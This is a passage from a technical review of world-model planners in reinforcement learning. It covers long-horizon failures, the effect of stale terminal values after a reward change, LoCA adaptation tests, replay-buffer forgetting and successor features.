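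One possible cause is prediction error, which grows as the model predicts further ahead. *Beyond the Next Step* found that LeWorldModel's long predictions drifted and never passed through the door. The paper's model, which can predict over intervals of different lengths, raised success at 100 steps from 36% to 68%. In *ProWorld* (2026), extending the planner's horizon from 5 steps to 20 lowered success from 78% to 60%, probably for the same reason.

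Another possible cause is the cost function. Suppose a delivery robot must reach an address directly across a canal, but the only bridge is 200 meters away. If the cost is the robot's distance from the address at the end of a short plan, every plan that heads for the bridge scores worse than staying put. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) argues that latent planners fail in this way because reaching a distant goal may require first moving away from it.

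There is good evidence that the cost function is often the cause when planning fails. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) links images from the training data into a graph, finds the shortest path to the goal, and has the planner aim for an image a few moves ahead on that path. In a point maze with goals 200 steps away, this raised success from 12% to 85% without changing the world model or the search. A more intensive search aimed at the distant goal succeeded only 9% of the time. Results from the two-room reproduction also support this explanation. Of the three versions of LeWorldModel, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals.

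The stored graph suits some changes of objective better than others. It works for any goal that the training images cover, but its shortest path minimizes the number of moves. If the robot's new objective were to make as little noise as possible, that path could still follow a short, noisy street unless someone added a noise cost to each link.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) measures the problem in robot manipulation. With predictions five steps long, the world models could reliably guide actions only toward targets 5 to 10 control steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53. Making the predictions long enough to reach the goal raised success from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation. The study also combined planning with a trained policy. The policy, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and written instructions, proposed several actions, and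 the world model chose among them. This raised the policy's success from 65% to 77%.

### New goals, new environments and new costs

For new goals, the amount and kind of data matter more than whether the agent plans. With the good recordings, Sobal and colleagues' trained policies all beat the planner, PLDM. When they cut the data to a few thousand steps, PLDM did best, succeeding nearly 50% of the time. When they removed every recording in which the agent passed through the door, the four goal-conditioned policies fell to between 8.4% and 26.3%, and PLDM fell to 34.4%. HILP, also a trained policy, still reached 100%, so a trained policy can also combine separate pieces of experience if its latent space has the right structure.

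The planner, PLDM, had its clearest advantage in new environments. Sobal and colleagues trained all six methods on recordings of random movement in a few mazes, then tested them in mazes with different walls. Only PLDM succeeded reliably, even when trained on five mazes. In a single fixed maze, every method had reached at least 97% success. MuZero, by contrast, did poorly in new mazes. One likely reason for the difference is that PLDM plans without a learned value function or policy, which would also have had to work in the new maze.

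The planner is fragile, however, when the scene's appearance changes. On a harder version of Push-T, LeWorldModel's planner succeeded 50.8% of the time. Changing the background color reduced its success to 6%, and changing the agent's color reduced it to 12%. The *stable-worldmodel* study did not test the trained policy under these changes, so it doesn't show whether a policy would do better.

Evidence is scarcest for new costs. Of these comparisons, only the evasion test gave both a planner and a trained policy a new kind of objective without further training. Tamassia and colleagues changed the reward formula, but only to move the goal. Some trained policies can also take on a new reward without retraining. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one such method, after seeing the new reward for a small number of states, performed about 80% as well on unseen tasks as agents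 fully trained for them. That figure is relative to other trained agents, not to a planner. None of these studies adds a term such as noise or energy use to the cost and then compares a planner with a trained policy.

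## What goes wrong when a planner relies on values learned for the old objective?

The planner that switched from approaching a goal to fleeing a pursuer had no value function, but planners for harder tasks usually do. If an engineer changes the reward without updating the value function, its values still reflect the old reward. Sometimes this does little harm, but in other cases the planner would do better without a value function.

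### Why planners use learned values

Planning over a long horizon takes a lot of computation, but a planner with a short horizon doesn't account for rewards beyond it. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that starts on its back and earns more reward the higher it raises its body. With a short horizon, the planner quickly makes the humanoid sit up, which earns reward immediately, but never finds the longer series of movements needed to stand. With a learned terminal value, the planner makes the humanoid stand, and it outperforms the planner without one at every horizon in the comparison.

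*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) reports something similar for a simulated radio-controlled car that has to circle at speed. Planners without a terminal value failed to learn to drift, because the benefit of a drift comes only after their horizon ends. *TACTIC* (2026) presents a controller for robot arms that touch things along their whole length. In a maze, the arm succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with a terminal value and 2 of 10 without one, which is consistent with the car result, though ten trials are few.

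A terminal value can encode nearly the whole task. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* removed every step-by-step reward from the humanoid's planner, leaving only the learned value of the state 64 steps ahead, and the humanoid still got up. Deleting the reward for height from the planner's objective would therefore have done very little to keep it down.

TD-MPC2, the planner with five networks, has the same weakness. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, write the score of a plan in essentially this form:

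$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, \pi(z_H)).$$

Here $z_h$ is the predicted latent state, $R$ the reward predictor, $\pi$ the trained policy, and $Q$ a value function of state and action. An engineer can quickly replace $R$ with a new formula, but the last term is still computed from $Q$ and $\pi$, which were trained for the old objective.

### A corridor with two exits

Eleven cells in a row, numbered 0 to 10, form a corridor with an exit at each end. At each step the agent must move one cell left or right. Reaching an exit gives a reward and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9 and the first step's reward counts in full, so an exit $k$ steps away with reward $r$ is worth $r \times 0.9^{k-1}$.

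During training, the left exit gave a reward of 4 and the right exit gave a reward of 2. The agent learned the correct values for those rewards, which are 4, 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 for cells 1 to 4. Then the left exit's reward drops to 1. Suppose the planner has a perfect model, a perfect search and the new rewards, but keeps the old values.

Suppose the agent is at cell 1 and plans two steps ahead. Leaving now scores 1. Stepping to cell 2 and back earns no reward, but the plan ends at cell 1, where the old value is 4, so it scores $0.81 \times 4 = 3.24$. The agent therefore steps to cell 2. There, the best plans end back at cell 2 and score 2.92, against 0.9 for leaving. If the agent moves to cell 3, the best plan leads back to cell 1. The agent therefore stays near the exit forever and collects nothing. The planner has the correct reward for the exit, but the old value of being next to the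 exit is higher than the new reward for using it, so the agent puts off leaving each time it replans.

From cell 4 the agent should go right. The right exit is six steps away and worth $2 \times 0.9^5 = 1.18$, while the left exit is worth only 0.73. The table compares the planner's scores from this cell.

| Horizon $H$ | Best plan that stays near the left exit | Leaving by the right exit |
|---|---|---|
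| 2 | 2.92 | Out of reach |
| 6 | 1.91 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| 12 | 1.02 | 1.18 |

The right exit is within the horizon at $H = 6$, but the planner heads for it only once $H$ reaches 12. The old values cause wrong choices at even longer horizons when the planner starts closer to the left exit, so it needs $H = 14$ to choose correctly from every cell.

Stale values that are too low are less harmful. If the left exit had given a reward of 1 in training and now gave 4, a planner at cell 4 with a three-step horizon would miss the improvement and walk to the right exit. It would get 1.18 instead of 2.92, but it would finish, whereas stale values that are too high can trap the agent where it earns nothing.

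### How much can a stale value cost?

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* proves a limit on the damage when the model and the search are exact. Let $e$ be the largest error of the terminal value at any state, measured against the correct values for the new objective. Then the total discounted reward that the agent loses is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^H e}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

The planner may overrate the end of the plan it chooses by $\gamma^H e$ and underrate the end of the best plan by the same amount, which gives a loss of up to $2\gamma^H e$ per plan. Each later plan starts $H$ steps after the previous one, so its loss is discounted by another factor of $\gamma^H$. Summing this series gives the denominator $1-\gamma^H$. This argument assumes the agent carries out each plan to the end. A planner that replans after every step, as MPC normally does, can repeat the mistake at every step. Its guarantee is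 the weaker $2\gamma^H e/(1-\gamma)$, which follows from other results in the same paper.

The amount an objective swap adds to $e$ has a simple bound. If the new reward differs from the old by at most $d$ at any step, the correct values change by at most $d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots = d/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $100d$, so a small change in the reward at every step can make the stored values badly wrong. In the corridor, $d$ is 3 and the bound is 30, but $e$ is only 3 because the exit gives its reward only once.

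A longer horizon reduces the factor $\gamma^H$, which halves about every seven steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only about every 69 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. The humanoid's planner used $\gamma = 0.99$ and a horizon of 64 steps, which still leaves 53% of any error in the terminal value.

The bound is very loose. For the corridor at $H = 12$ it is 2.36, or 16.9 with replanning at every step, although no agent in the corridor can earn more than 2 in total and the true loss from cell 4 is zero. The bound is loose partly because it assumes the largest error at the end of every plan, always in the most damaging direction, whereas an error that is the same at the end of every plan changes no decision. It also ignores the margin by which the best first move beats the others. The planner chooses correctly as soon as the discounted error is too small to overturn that margin. Bertsekas notes more generally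 that with finitely many states and discounting, a long enough lookahead gives exactly the optimal policy, however bad the terminal values are.

Bertsekas also shows that lookahead amounts to one step of Newton's method, the standard way of solving an equation by following its tangent, applied to Bellman's equation. Close to the solution, this makes the loss shrink much faster than the error in the values. The old values should therefore still be useful after a slight change of weights, but a new address across town may leave them too far from the solution for this to hold.

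Real planners also have imperfect models. Sikchi and colleagues extend the bound to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\,C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H e\,\right], \qquad C = \epsilon_m\Big(H\gamma^H V_{\max} + R_{\max}\sum_{k=1}^{H-1} k\gamma^k\Big),$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is the largest error in the model's one-step predictions, $\epsilon_p$ is the shortfall of an imperfect search, and $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and value. After $k$ steps the predictions may be off by $k$ times $\epsilon_m$, so the model's contribution to the error in each plan's score, $C$, grows with the horizon. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound of the same kind. A longer horizon thus relies less on old values and more on distant predictions. That is a bad exchange if the model drifts, as in the ProWorld experiments,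 where going from 5 steps to 20 lowered success.

The error $e$ is already above zero before the objective changes. Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the rewards its policy actually earned on the original tasks. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% for two tasks with a humanoid that has 61 controls. They attribute this to a mismatch between the planner, which collects the data, and the policy, whose performance on its own the value function estimates. The policy would often go to states that the planner avoids, so there is little data to correct overestimates there. TD-MPC2 still performs well on some tasks because its lookahead reduces the weight of these errors. Changing the objective adds to the errors and may also send the planner to states it used to avoid.

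### The policy that suggests plans

Like the value function, the trained policy that proposes candidate plans, if the planner has one, is tied to the old task. It acts as a *prior*, which determines the plans that the search treats as likely before it has scored any of them.

Sikchi and colleagues give the prior a formal role. Their planner gives each action sequence $\tau$ a probability proportional to

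$$p_{\text{prior}}(\tau)\, e^{L(\tau)/\eta},$$

where $L$ is the sequence's predicted total reward and $\eta$ works like MPPI's temperature. Suppose the delivery robot's old policy proposes the road 99% of the time and the towpath 1%. Before the planner gives both routes equal weight, the towpath has to score higher by $\eta \ln 99$, or about $4.6\eta$. Finite sampling makes this worse. If the policy proposes the towpath once in a thousand times, a planner that draws 300 candidates will miss it about three times in four, and then its score doesn't matter.

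They deliberately keep the planner close to the policy. As in TD-MPC2, the planner gathers the data but the value function estimates the policy's returns, so learning becomes unstable if the planner and policy behave too differently. Without the restriction, their simulated walker learned poorly. When learning from fixed recordings, they take all the initial proposals from the policy. These choices make sense for learning one task, but after the objective changes, they keep the planner close to behavior learned for the old one.

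Lin and colleagues restrict the policy instead of the search, training it to stay close to what the planner has done. An unrestricted search should adapt more easily to a new reward, but the policy becomes a more faithful copy of behavior on the old task. TD-MPC2 also uses the policy to choose the action at which it evaluates the terminal value, so an engineer who replaces the reward has to account for the policy in both the search and the terminal value.

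*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) provides some evidence from a robot whose reward changed during training. Its method, MPAIL2, infers the reward from demonstrations, so the reward changes quickly early in training and then settles. While the reward was changing, the policy fell behind the best plan under the current reward, and it fell further behind when the reward changed faster. Early in training, the planner succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy alone. Once the reward had settled, the policy did better than the planner. Part of the early gap may reflect an untrained policy, but the link with the speed of the change suggests that learning from outdated rewards also contributed.

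Ignoring the old policy's proposals after a swap, or mixing in plenty of random ones, may fix the problem for a wheeled robot but probably not for a humanoid. In the earlier experiments by Byravan and colleagues, planning from random candidates could not make a humanoid walk, even with a perfect simulator.

### A longer horizon, or no terminal value

Several experiments confirm that a longer horizon makes up for bad values, although none of them changes the reward. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* used a value function trained for one humanoid on humanoids with larger heads, and longer horizons reduced the damage. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) found the same for ordinary learning errors. In a pendulum swing-up task, the total cost fell from 4.57 with a one-step horizon to 4.50 with ten steps and 4.41 with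 20. They also warn that with a longer horizon, a gradient-based search is more likely to settle on a plan that is only locally optimal.

The crudest remedy is to set the terminal value to zero everywhere, and it works surprisingly well in the corridor. The largest error falls from 3 with the old values to 2, the highest correct value. At cell 1, the planner leaves at once. At cell 4, it chooses the right-hand exit once $H$ reaches 6, half the horizon it needed with the old values. With $H$ at 4 or 5, its search reaches only the left exit, so it takes that exit for a value of 0.73. With $H$ below 4, it finds no reward and its moves are arbitrary.

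So a stale value can be worse than none, but using none also introduces an error, which in the worst case is as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Without a value, a planner controlling a machine that can fall over may not be able to plan as far ahead as it needs to.

Morita, Yamamori and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control*, using a simulated robot that balances on two wheeled legs. On flat ground, planning without a terminal value kept the robot upright with a horizon of 60 or 70 steps, but with 40 or 50 it fell early in the run. On a slope, it needed 70 or 80 steps. In a test on 15° slopes, a horizon of 0.6 seconds was long enough for good control, but the computer could not finish planning within the 10 milliseconds between commands. Sending a command every 13 milliseconds instead gave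 the computer enough time but made the robot more likely to fall.

### Values that take the goal as an input

Morita and colleagues point out that a terminal value learned for one task prevents the operator from changing the target during the run. They therefore made the goal an input to the value function, written $V(x, g)$. The goal $g$ consists of a forward speed and a turning rate, plus the angle of the slope when there is one. In each training episode, they drew a random goal, let the planner pursue it, and trained the value function on the resulting costs. After 150 episodes of at most ten seconds each, the operator could change $g$ in the cost and the value function together.

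On flat ground, the planner performed as well with these values and a 40-step horizon as it did without them and with a 70-step horizon. On slopes, 46 steps with the values matched 80 without them. The robot followed a figure of eight on both surfaces while its target speeds and turning rates changed continually. The longest computation took 7.7 milliseconds on flat ground and 8.7 on the slope, within the 10-millisecond limit.

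The value function also had to work on the kinds of ground where the robot would be used. In the 15° test, the robot fell in 6 of 10 trials where the ground changed slope. After Morita and colleagues added random bumps to the training terrain, it fell in none. They then pushed the robot sideways with a force of 40 newtons, which spun it around. It recovered with a planning horizon of 0.4 seconds but fell with a horizon of 0.24 seconds, which made it rely more on the learned values. All of these tests were run in simulation.

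Jordana and colleagues tested a planner with a learned value function on a real industrial robot arm. The value function takes two extra inputs, the target position for the hand and the pose of an obstacle, a thin rod 76 centimeters long. Training took 3 hours 20 minutes on ordinary processors. The planner looks ten steps, or half a second, ahead and replans 100 times a second. It had to move the hand back and forth between two points on either side of the rod. Without the value function as a terminal value, the planner tried to move the hand under the rod and got stuck there. With it, the planner lifted the hand over the rod. This incurred a higher penalty at first, because the arm had to move faster, but the total penalty was lower because the hand reached the target. Both planners started each search from the same initial guess, so the terminal value accounts for the difference.

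In both studies, the goal can change without further training, but only within the range the designers chose beforehand. Morita and colleagues trained on speeds up to 1 meter per second and slopes up to 25°. Jordana and colleagues placed the rod within a 10-centimeter cube and tilted it by up to about 6°. When they tilted the real rod further, the arm no longer reliably found a way around it. A goal input also doesn't help with a new kind of cost term. For example, neither robot could be told to make less noise, because $g$ has no entry for it.

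A learned terminal cost can depend on the surroundings as well as the goal. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) trained several such costs for a world of two rooms joined by a doorway. They still partly worked when the doorway moved, but all of them failed when the wall between the rooms was at a different angle.

### Recomputing the values

If the model is still right, the planner's owner can use it to calculate new values. Reiter and colleagues explain that this works because, when $\gamma$ is below 1, repeatedly applying Bellman's equation to every state converges to the correct values from any starting point. In the corridor, it is faster to discard the stale values and start from zero, which takes 8 sweeps through the cells instead of 14.

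A robot has too many states to sweep through, so a network has to learn the values from samples. This took Jordana and colleagues 2 minutes 40 seconds for the pendulum, 12 minutes for a point moving around an obstacle, and over three hours for the arm. The samples come from the model, so the robot doesn't have to practice the new task, but the model must be able to predict the new reward. TD-MPC2's model may not be able to, because the old reward helped shape its latent states. MPAIL2 avoids this problem by training its encoder without the reward. When its developers also trained the encoder on the reward and value losses, as TD-MPC2 does, the latent states collapsed in four of five runs, and total successes fell by more than half.

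*Rollout*, which Bertsekas recommends as simple and reliable, needs no new value function. At the end of each candidate plan, the planner simulates an existing policy in the model and adds up the rewards. It can use the old trained policy, whose actions are out of date but are scored with the new reward. In the corridor, the old policy goes left from every cell up to 8 and right from cell 9. With rollout, the planner at cell 1 leaves at once, and at cell 4 it turns right once $H$ reaches 5, a horizon one step shorter than it needs with no terminal value. The disadvantage is that the simulations take computing time at every decision. Successor features store a policy's predicted future in a form that can be combined with a new reward, so the planner doesn't have to simulate the policy each time.

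For a robot that has to reach a place, a route planner may already compute the values. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (Hatch and Boots, 2021) uses a planner that grows a tree of paths backward from the goal and labels every branching point with its remaining distance. Normally the controller follows the best path and discards the rest of the tree, but Hatch and Boots kept the whole tree to provide terminal values. For each candidate trajectory, MPPI looks up the branching points near the trajectory's end, adds the distance to each point to that point's remaining distance to the goal, and uses the lowest sum as the terminal value.

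In simulated courses with stationary obstacles, planning with the full tree worked only slightly better than planning with its best path alone. A stick-shaped robot failed in 1.8% of trials with the tree and 2.2% with the single path, and 1% of the successful runs in each case involved a collision. When obstacles moved, failures rose sharply for the single path but only slightly for the tree, because the robot could switch to another branch. Each decision took about 15 milliseconds with the tree and 7 with the single path. A new destination requires a new tree, but growing one is much quicker than training a network. If the new objective is quietness, the route planner has to measure the tree's branches in noise instead of distance. The method also gives an infinite cost to any plan that ends too far from the tree, so a robot that strays that far has no values to guide it.

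The *LoCA* experiments test whether learning agents can correct their values by themselves when they find out about a changed reward only by experience.

### Keeping constraints out of the value function

A planner can enforce limits as hard constraints instead of building them into the value function. Jordana and colleagues' planner does this for 14 minimum distances between parts of the arm and the rod or the table, which apply at every step of the plan. The value function only provides a direction. When the rod was at an unfamiliar angle and the value function stopped being useful, the arm sometimes got stuck but still avoided the rod. The measured distances sometimes fell slightly below the limit because the solver did not always have time to finish, but a safety margin around the arm covered the shortfall.

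Sikchi and colleagues also enforce safety in the planner. They predict the outcome of each candidate plan with several models and require even the most pessimistic prediction to stay within the safety limit. In simulated navigation tasks, this method was at least as safe as trained policies with built-in constraints, and it learned much faster. But the limit was in place from the start of training, so their results don't show what happens when someone adds one later.

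A constraint of this kind applies only up to the horizon. If the firm bans its robots from a footbridge, a planner that looks 1.4 meters ahead will never plan a step onto the bridge. But if the old values still treat the bridge as the quickest way across, the robot may go up to it and wait there, like the agent beside the left exit. The danger is greater with a fast vehicle, because the value function may assign a high value to a state from which the vehicle can no longer stop in time. Control engineers guard against this by requiring every plan to end in a *terminal safe set*, a set of states from which the machine can continue to stay within its limits.

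## Do agents with world models adapt when they must discover the reward change themselves?

In the corridor, the planner had the new rewards from the start, and only its values were out of date. Many agents instead learn the reward from experience, so after a change they have to encounter the new reward, correct their model of it, and work out how the correction affects distant places. Several well-known agents with world models failed at this between 2020 and 2022, including one that plans at every step.

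### Lowering the worth of an outcome

Psychologists use a similar test to tell *goal-directed* behavior, which depends on what an action leads to, from *habit*, which repeats whatever paid off before. In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter makes one reward less attractive and checks whether the subject stops working for it. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, tested 18 men who had been asked to fast for six hours. The men first learned which symbols on a screen brought sips of chocolate milk and which brought tomato juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they refused more. Finally they chose between the symbols again, but neither drink arrived, so they could not learn from an unpleasant sip. A man could avoid the symbols for the less attractive drink only by combining what they used to bring with what that drink was now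 worth to him.

The same men did a *two-step task*, in which each first choice usually led to one pair of further options and occasionally to the other pair. When an unusual transition leads to a reward, someone acting from habit tends to repeat the first choice, but someone using a model of the task tends to switch, because the other choice leads to the rewarded pair more often. The men who relied more on a model also tended to respond more to devaluation. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the two-step and devaluation tasks measure the same ability.

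Animals can do this too. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after filling up on the flavor it had delivered. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Edward Tolman's account of rats that explored a maze without food. Once food appeared, they soon performed nearly as well as rats that had always found food there.

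### The LoCA setup

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a test of this kind for learning agents, the *Local Change Adaptation* (LoCA) setup. The environment has two terminals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching either ends the run, and there are no other rewards. A one-way zone surrounds T1, and an agent that enters it cannot get out again. The experiment has three phases:

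1. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. The agent starts anywhere and learns to head for T1 from most places.
2. T1 now gives 1. The agent always starts inside the one-way zone, so it experiences the lower reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The rewards stay the same, and the agent can again explore everywhere.

By the start of phase 3, the agent has had enough experience to work out that it should go to T2. To see whether it has done so, van Seijen and colleagues regularly paused training in phase 3 and measured the fraction $f_i$ of test runs that reached T2 in time. The *LoCA regret* is

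$$\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that goes to T2 from the outset has zero regret.

The first experiments tested agents that store their knowledge in tables, in a grid of 25 by 4 cells. Sarsa, like Q-learning, learns action values without a model. The replanning agent learns a model of transitions and rewards and recomputes its values from that model at every step. The table shows regret, in thousands of training steps, for agents that learned the new task from scratch and for agents that had been through the first two phases.

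| Agent | From scratch | After phases 1 and 2 (LoCA regret) |
|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 7.3 | 0 |
| Full replanning, five times as many states | 33.0 | 0 |
| Model, but updates only the current state's value | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Sarsa | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |

When irrelevant states were added, the replanning agent learned from scratch slightly more slowly than Sarsa, but its LoCA regret was still zero. The test therefore measures how well an agent applies new information from one part of its environment to the rest, separately from how fast it learns.

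Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the scoring in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They test the agent across the whole environment during phase 2, while it trains only near T1, and call it adaptive if its return is close to the best possible. They use phase 3 only to check that the agent can learn the new task at all.

### Values and models tied to the old policy

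Wan and colleagues identified four ways an agent with a model can fail this test. Two occur even when the agent stores everything in tables.

One way an agent with a world model can fail to adapt is by updating values only for the states it visits. In phase 2 it visits only the zone around T1, so every value outside the zone still reflects the old reward of 4. Wan and colleagues compared two agents that were identical except for where they applied Bellman's equation. The agent that updated a randomly chosen state at each step adapted, and the agent that updated its current state did not. The second agent did even worse than Sarsa in phase 2, because Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected 1, while the second agent mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, much like the planner trapped beside the corridor's left exit.

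An agent can also fail because its model depends on the old policy. Suppose a model predicts where the agent will be in two steps, given only its first action. The prediction then depends on the second action taken by the policy that produced the training data. In the corridor, the old policy goes left from cell 5, so the model predicts that an agent stepping right from cell 4 will end up back at cell 4. The agent can't find a route to the right exit with this model, however much it plans. In the grid experiments by van Seijen and colleagues, a five-step model learned a single task faster than a one-step model, but its LoCA regret was 34,770 steps, compared with 1,680 for the one-step model.

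### What MuZero's model learns

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. T1 was the top of the hill and T2 was the bottom, where the cart had to be almost at rest. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2,240 steps and Sarsa's was 7,300, so MuZero transferred something useful but did not fully adapt. With other settings, MuZero's regret rose as high as 6,120. Doubling the number of simulations per move made little difference.

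Wan and colleagues attribute part of this to how MuZero updates its values. It stores the result of each search with the state it started from, and later trains its value function on these results. In phase 2, the stored results for states outside the zone never change. The search relies on the learned values beyond its horizon, and a short search leaves much of their error in place, as the bound on terminal-value error implies. MuZero's *reanalyse* procedure, which repeats the search on old trajectories with the latest network, could refresh the stored results, but those trajectories still contain the reward of 4.

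The model is a further obstacle. MuZero trains it to predict only rewards, values and actions, not the next image or state, an approach known as *value equivalence*. Its latent states, like TD-MPC's, may therefore omit details that only a later reward makes relevant.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well MuZero's learned model predicts the rewards of different action sequences in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the video game Breakout. The model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero's own policy was less likely to choose. This is a serious weakness when the reward changes, because the best plan may then be one that the old policy almost never tried.

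He and colleagues then ran the search without the trained policy's suggestions, giving every action the same initial weight, and replaced the value network with random simulations in the model. Planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than with an exact model. They concluded that the policy's suggestions both speed up the search and keep it among actions whose outcomes the model predicts well. An engineer who discards the old policy's suggestions after changing the objective, so that they don't bias the search toward the old one, may therefore expose the planner to larger model errors.

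### A planner with the wrong reward

PlaNet chooses its actions by CEM in a learned latent model and has no value function, so outdated values cannot affect its choices. Van Seijen and colleagues could not measure its regret because it failed to learn the Mountain Car task, which takes 80 to 120 steps. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which trains a policy inside its world model, on an easier task, Reacher. The agent sees camera images and moves a two-part arm to one of two targets, earning a reward for each step the arm stays there.

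Both agents learned the original task but failed to adapt in phase 2. PlaNet failed because of its reward predictor, which led it to plan at every step for a reward that was no longer correct. Its search did not seem to be the bottleneck. Reaching a target takes about 25 actions on average, and PlaNet planned 50 steps ahead, comparing 4,000 candidates in each of 25 rounds.

The reward predictor failed in one of two ways, depending on what the agent did with its *replay buffer*, the store of past experience on which it trains its networks. If the agent kept the old data, the buffer contained both the old rewards of 4 at T1 and the new rewards of 1. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 then predicted about 2.5 at T1, still more than the 2 available at T2. If the agent discarded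 the old data, it learned the correct reward at T1 but forgot the reward at T2 because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a network on data from one region can overwrite what it learned about others.

These agents date from 2019 and 2020, and their results are now outdated. But the dilemma can affect any network that must learn a changed reward from a mixture of old and new experience.

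### Deleting only the outdated experience

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues made PlaNet and DreamerV2 adaptive by changing which experience the agents delete. An ordinary buffer removes the oldest data when it is full, regardless of which states they came from. With *local forgetting*, the agent first explores at random and trains a small network to place states that are one action apart close together. Afterwards, when a new observation arrives and its neighborhood in the buffer is full, the agent deletes the oldest observation from that neighborhood. In phase 2, new data from around T1 therefore replace the old data from that area, and the data about T2 survive.

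With this buffer, both agents came close to the best possible return in phase 2 of the Reacher test, and DreamerV2 also did when the targets moved between episodes. On Mountain Car, a simpler agent adapted with about 30,000 stored observations but failed with the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides up the model as well as the buffer. Its agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own reward head. When an unfamiliar reward appears, the agent deletes the old data for the affected group and retrains only that group's head. It adapted much faster than an agent using local forgetting, including when the rewards were noisy, and needed about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent.

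Both remedies suit a reward change in one place. If a delivery firm began penalizing its robots for noise, the reward would change on every street, and a robot would have to revisit many of them before its buffer was up to date. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also note that their tasks need little exploration and fairly short plans, and that harder tasks may require better planning too.

There appear to be no published LoCA results for DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 or the latent planners of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent evidence concerns changes in dynamics, not reward. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, doubled gravity for a simulated walker controlled by DreamerV3. After the initial recovery period, an agent that kept all its old data had an average return of 256, while one that kept only its latest 10,000 observations had 459. When gravity rose by only half, keeping the old data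 was better, with a return of about 900 compared with 716. Old data can therefore still hold back a newer agent. But gravity affects every step the walker takes, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent that observes a change in one place adjusts its behavior elsewhere. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) leaves changes of reward to future work.

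### Being given the new reward

An agent that receives the new reward function avoids most of these difficulties. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, gave a simulated robot arm six tasks in turn, such as opening a door and pressing a button. The arm's planner used CEM without a value function, and the experimenters replaced its reward function whenever the task changed. The agent still had to learn the dynamics around each new object without forgetting the earlier ones. To prevent forgetting, Liu and colleagues used a wide network in which only the last layer learns. They update that layer from running totals over all past data, so new observations add to the old ones instead of overwriting them.

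After all six tasks, this planner succeeded 73% of the time on average. A planner with an ordinary deep network matched that figure when it kept training on all past data, but reached only 25% when it trained on the current task alone. Trained policies reached at most 42%, even with methods designed to prevent forgetting. The results are good evidence that a planner can reuse its dynamics model under new rewards, but the planner never had to discover those rewards itself, so they don't show whether it can.

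An agent must also reach the changed reward to discover it. LoCA puts the agent next to it, but outside the laboratory an agent may never go there. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports that agents that have stopped exploring struggle to notice a new shortcut while their old route still works. In these tests, DreamerV2's world model also kept predicting harm from lava after the environment had changed.

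The delivery robot could face the same problem. If the firm adds a charge to the road, a robot that learns costs from experience will encounter the charge on its next trip, although it may need many more trips to correct its reward model and values. If the firm instead makes the towpath cheaper, a robot that always takes the road may never detect the change. A planner that receives the new cost directly can use it without having tried the towpath.

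## Can a value function be built so that its reward can be swapped?

A learned terminal value becomes outdated when the reward changes because an ordinary value function stores only a total. A total of 9.2 doesn't show how much the robot gained by delivering parcels and how much it lost by using energy, so the planner can't recalculate it when the penalty for energy use increases. *Successor features* avoid this problem by storing amounts such as parcels delivered and energy used separately, without the reward weights.

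### Amounts and prices

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from rewards of the form

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w.$$

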